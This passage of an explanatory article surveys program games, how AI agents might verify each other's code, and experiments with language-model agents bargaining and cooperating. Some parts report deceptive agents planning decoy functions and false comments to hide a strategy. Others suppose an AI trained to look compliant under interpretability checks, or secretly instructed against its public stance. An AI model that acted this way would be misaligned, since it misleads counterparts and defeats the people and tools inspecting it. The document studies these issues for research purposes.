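| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8, a signal based on behaviour and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. That level of transparency leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

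The last row shows the effect of requiring certainty. Any blur leaves some probability that the other program is DefectBot, which never passes the test, so a program with a caution of 1 cooperates only when transparency is complete. Programs with lower caution cooperate with much less information, but they are easier to fool.

The results above, including the sharp thresholds, assume that a program can't prove within its budget that another program's search failed. Whether it can is unresolved. If it can, the thresholds are no longer sharp: high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. The numbers also depend on the choice of programs and on giving them all the same caution and kind of signal.

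The main finding may not apply to bargaining. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so there is nothing to haggle over. When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, more transparency might help them avoid a fight, but it might also reveal that Bob would concede, and he would then lose his half. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always preserves the equilibria available at lower levels.

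What the signal measures also matters. In an earlier interview with Filan, Oesterheld described work in which each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. That can be enough for cooperation. But if the number can measure anything, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including some that are worse for a player than every equilibrium of the original game.

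### What could Alice check in practice?

Bob could give Alice his program's **exact code or weights**. She would then know which program he has and could run it as often as she liked. If it is a neural network, though, she might still be unable to predict what it would do in a situation she hadn't tried. Bob may also not want to reveal the code or weights. Oesterheld gives the example of trading firms, which don't want competitors to learn how their algorithms work.

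Secure hardware could reduce this problem. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* explains that this lets a user check a model's cryptographic fingerprint without seeing its weights. On one recent generation of Nvidia chips, the protection slows computation by no more than 7%, so it is practical for large models. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. A matching fingerprint shows only that the program is the one Alice expects, so someone must already have examined that program. She can guard against a later substitution by asking for a new attestation when bargaining begins. Attestation still doesn't bind Bob to the program's decision if he is free to ignore it.

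**Smart contracts** can bind Bob, at least when they control what is at stake. If a contract holds the 100 units as digital assets, Alice can read the rule that will divide them. Bob could also deposit money that he forfeits if he accepts less than 50, much like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, though someone else could secretly agree to reimburse him. Some contracts let their owners replace the code, so Alice has to check for that too. Smart contracts already handle real money, but they can't verify the AI that chooses the demands or prevent a fight outside the system.

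If Bob's AI follows written directions, Alice could check its **instructions**. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in a program game could be prompts that language models interpret. A prompt is much easier to read than a set of weights, and people already direct AI agents with prompts. But Alice can't see whether Bob has told the AI something else. In the earlier interview, Oesterheld discusses an owner who publicly tells an AI to treat threats against a dummy bank account as seriously as real ones, then secretly tells it not to give in to them. His proposal has to assume that the owner can't do this. Even without secret instructions, Bob could choose an unusually stubborn AI from the ten on the market and give it the same prompt as everyone else. Alice therefore needs to verify the model and everything it has been told, and to know that neither will change before the negotiation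 ends.

**Interpretability tools** address how a network will behave, which a fingerprint doesn't reveal. They might show Alice whether Bob's AI has really adopted a floor of 50, including in situations she can't test. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents identify the parts of a model's computation that let them reason about its behaviour. In November 2026, they still described this as future work and wrote that much remained to be done to connect their toy programs to large neural networks. Until the tools can support a proof, Alice can use their findings only to form a belief about how Bob's AI will behave. Bob might also train his AI to look compliant or stubborn when examined with the tools he expects Alice to use.

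A **trusted third party** could inspect both programs and report only whether each passes an agreed test. This would protect Bob's secrets, and the same party could supply the shared randomness that simulation sometimes needs. Cooper and colleagues describe a related theoretical model by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which a common device simulates the whole interaction for the players. The inspector would have as much difficulty as Alice in predicting a neural network, and its certificate would not cover a program installed after the inspection. It might also have interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* cites a result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard auction designs stop working if the auctioneer can profit from what the bidders reveal. Alice and Bob could run the inspector's program on secure hardware that deletes the information it collects, but they would then have to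 verify that program too.

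## What have experiments with language models and learning agents found?

If Alice can't prove anything about Bob's program, she could ask a language model to read it and predict what it will do. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly in games simpler than dividing 100 units.

### Can a language model predict what a program will do?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers. They removed comments and class names, and in the hardest version they also replaced function and variable names with meaningless strings.

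The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on code without comments and class names, and 84% of the time on the hardest version. Reasoning step by step helped weaker models a lot. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict. These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably score higher.

Alice could make good use of a test this accurate. Suppose it is right 88% of the time, both about programs that would accept getting nothing and about programs that insist on half. Alice should demand everything only if the chance that Bob will accept is above 2/3. When the test reports that he would accept, the chance is above 2/3 if more than about 21% of the programs she might face would concede. If only 10% would, the same result raises the chance to just 45%, and she should ask for half.

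However, Alice's question is harder than the one in the experiment. The models had to predict how programs would behave against one simple opponent, and nobody had written those programs to mislead. Bob's program may respond to Alice's code, and Bob has a reason to hide any willingness to concede.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read each other's code. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-move match. Each program received its opponent's current code as an input, but the model writing it could see only the code from the previous round.

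These experiments used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. All three types generally scored best against cooperative partners. The score-maximising and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

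Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly used feints. Agents that simply maximised their score mixed defence and exploitation.

In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always chased coins by the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, with a decoy function and false comments to make the program look as simple as its opponent's. The program it submitted contained neither. The prediction step was visible in the code under bland function names, so a careful reader could have found it.

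The programs inspected their opponent's code much less after the first round. From then on, the models usually wrote their response to the opponent's previous program directly into their new one, and only 9.9% of strategies had no clear link to that program. This is weaker conditioning than Alice's, because the response may no longer fit if the opponent has changed its program. Over time, the programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the models settled on variants of tit for tat, and more complex in the Coin Game.

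Tit for tat uses only the history of the match, so cooperation here doesn't show that reading code caused it. In a one-off negotiation, Alice would have no history to rely on. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study by Hutter, in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

The researchers simulated populations in which more successful types become more common, to see which goals would survive competition. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive.

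In a separate experiment, closer to the classic program games, the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs without requiring an exact match. Pairs of these programs played ten matches of 20 rounds and cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These programs look much less brittle than one that cooperates only with its copy. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat as a fallback, which could produce the same pattern even if the programs never compared code.

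None of these programs searched for proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models can meet safety requirements that a machine can check.

### Strategies in plain language

If a language model will interpret the other side's code anyway, players could submit strategies written in ordinary language instead. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) tested this with nine short documents. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass paired every document with every other, and with itself, in both roles.

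Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The table shows the three highest-scoring strategies and the two lowest-scoring, which are the two that ignore the other player's document.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other player would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not with overly generous ones | 59.0 |
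| Chivalry | Treat the other player as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take everything | 40.4 |

When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares only if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule. For two FairBots, cooperation follows from Löb's theorem. Here, the language model acting as judge chose sharing. Glass points out that this choice came from the model and not from the strategies, so a different judge might choose differently.

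Conditional strategies can also punish each other, even when both are meant to reward cooperation. The strategy Cooperation coalition takes everything from players who always share, because their generosity makes selfishness profitable. Another strategy, Chivalry, punishes anyone who takes everything from those players. Because the two strategies differ in how they treat a third party, they take everything from each other, and each scores 4.1 from their two encounters instead of 6.9. Kokotajlo's example of two AIs with different definitions of bullying has the same structure, with far higher stakes.

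Glass's game resembles the division of 100 units more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, but the dictator's decision is final, so neither player risks a fight. The scores also assume that extra units matter less to a player who already has many, which makes sharing better overall than taking, whereas Alice and Bob value every unit equally. When Glass changed the payoffs so that every unit counted equally, the conditional strategies lost their advantage, and the three leading strategies and Selfish each ended up with a quarter of the population.

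### Learning to reply to a known program

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses a language model to find a good reply to an opponent's code. Two agents take turns in the following loop:

1. One agent's program stays fixed, and the language model reads it and writes a program for the other agent.
2. The system runs the new program. Any error messages go back to the model so that it can correct the code.
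3. If the program works, the two programs play several games, and the model receives a record of the moves and payoffs.
4. An optimiser uses this feedback to revise the model's instructions in words, and the model tries again.
5. After several attempts, the agents switch roles. At the end, the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

The researchers used o4-mini to test the loop on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The agents reached the best outcome in all three. In a version of one of these games, the Climbing Game, each player gets 11 from the best outcome but can lose 30 from a mismatch. The agents reached the best outcome almost immediately.

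The programs did less well in a grid world where both players must be in position to collect each item of food. Some games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but average performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. The procedure selected the 16th step's programs because they had scored highest.

The language model reads the opponent's code and writes a reply before play, and the final programs don't read each other's code while playing. This works when both sides want the same outcome, but in bargaining it would favour whoever started with the higher demand. If Bob's first program rigidly demands 60, Alice's best reply is to demand 40, and Bob's best reply to that is to keep demanding 60. The final selection wouldn't correct this, because every efficient division has the same combined payoff.

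### Proposing and accepting commitments

Zhu and colleagues let agents make commitments without inspecting each other's programs. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

The agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error what to propose, when to commit and what to do without an agreement. Their training method, differentiable commitment learning, takes into account how a proposal affects the other agents' willingness to commit. An optional addition penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting without a commitment. The researchers compared their method with three alternatives:

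- agents that learn independently and cannot make commitments
- agents that can follow a mediator trained to maximise everyone's combined payoff
- agents that can agree to transfer rewards to each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment learners ended up cooperating, while the independent agents and those with reward transfers defected. Agents with an unrestricted mediator came second, and those whose mediator could only make recommendations they would want to follow didn't settle on either outcome. The commitment learners also did best in a longer grid game. They cooperated even when each had to estimate how the others made decisions, though their behaviour fluctuated more before settling.

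Another game was closer to bargaining. When one player gained 2, the other lost 1, and if both insisted on gaining, both got 0, so no agreement about a single round could help both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns. Over 16 rounds, this earns each of them 8 before any discount for delay, while the alternatives had lower payoffs. Taking turns is an obvious compromise here because the players are in symmetrical positions.

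The method also worked in a game where up to ten agents decide whether to contribute to a common fund. The agents agreed to the joint proposal more than 99% of the time.

Requiring everyone to commit protects an agent from being bound while its opponent remains free, but it does less to settle who gets what. For example, if Alice and Bob both propose 60 for themselves, they can see that their proposals conflict before committing. But either can refuse any other division in the hope of a better one, and if they don't agree, they still have to choose their demands without a commitment.

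In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested commitments with six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which individual incentives work against cooperation. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

In one version, players could hand their decisions to a mediator with a public plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting independently. In another version, players could agree to contracts that require payments based on what each player does. The models designed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use.

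The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average. They score 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After the more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Nearly all the newer models defected almost every time without a mechanism, but cooperated when binding commitments were available, usually giving self-interested reasons. Most could also design suitable commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

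The results for contracts hint at a problem with how the benefits are divided. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Some models therefore got more than an equal share, either through the agreed payments or by taking advantage of generous partners. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test games in which players read each other's programs, but they suggest doing so next.

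### Bargaining without access to the other program

In other experiments, language models divide a surplus but can't inspect each other's programs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models with private information bargained over a supply contract. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and secured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay. But they took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark, and the delay cost 21–34% of the possible surplus.

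Almost all the negotiations ended in agreement, but this is little evidence of what would happen if the agents could lock in their demands. The study does suggest that owners have a related choice, because they can decide how patient an agent will be when they deploy it, even though its patience doesn't change how much delay hurts them. This resembles Schelling's negotiator, who gains an advantage by sending an agent with strict instructions.

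*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has a buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and neither gets a payoff if they run out of time. It varies how much they know about the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest the seller would accept. If Alice knew Bob's limit, she would know which prices he could accept without being worse off, but not what his program has committed him to do.

### Can language models make conflict less harmful?

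Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether a model can treat a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business. A model with a surrogate goal should be just as likely to give in if the rival instead threatens to burn $100.

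They wrote 101 scenarios with matching pairs of threats and compared four methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was to train a model on its own responses to the ordinary threats, but paired with the surrogate ones. The third divided the task into three separate prompts:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
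3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

The input to the model making the final decision doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse merely because the threat is harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, it must treat both threats alike. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting.

Training and the three-step method matched the responses about equally well, and both did far better than a simple prompt. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, while simple prompting and training sometimes had strong unwanted effects on other behaviour. When the first of the three steps finds no surrogate threat, the model handles the scenario as usual.

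These results show that a model can come close to concession equivalence, one of the conditions for a surrogate goal to work. The experiments measured only how the threatened model responded, so they don't show whether a threatening agent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch targets.

Carrying out a prepared method is also easier than recognising when to use one. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks. It plans to test whether models fail to consider such improvements when they are relevant, or endorse commitments that would rule them out. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models would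 apply to later ones.

The Center is also developing a benchmark to find out which parts of its research it can delegate to AI. By default, it plans to keep the benchmark internal, partly because training models on it might improve their general reasoning.

### What these experiments have not tested

No agent in these experiments chooses its demand by searching for a proof about the other agent's program. Language models can produce relevant proofs, since they wrote most of the computer-checked theory by Duclaux and colleagues. An agent could have a model propose a proof and confirm it with a simple checker, but these studies don't test whether that would work during a negotiation.

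The experiments also don't combine readable programs with a choice among many efficient divisions and a costly fight if demands clash. Glass's game has readable strategies but no fight, and the bargaining studies don't have readable programs. The experiments don't test renegotiation programs against each other or let agents choose how early to commit to a demand. They therefore don't measure how often agents with Alice's options would fight, or whether a fallback such as the Pareto meet minimum would lead them to demand more.
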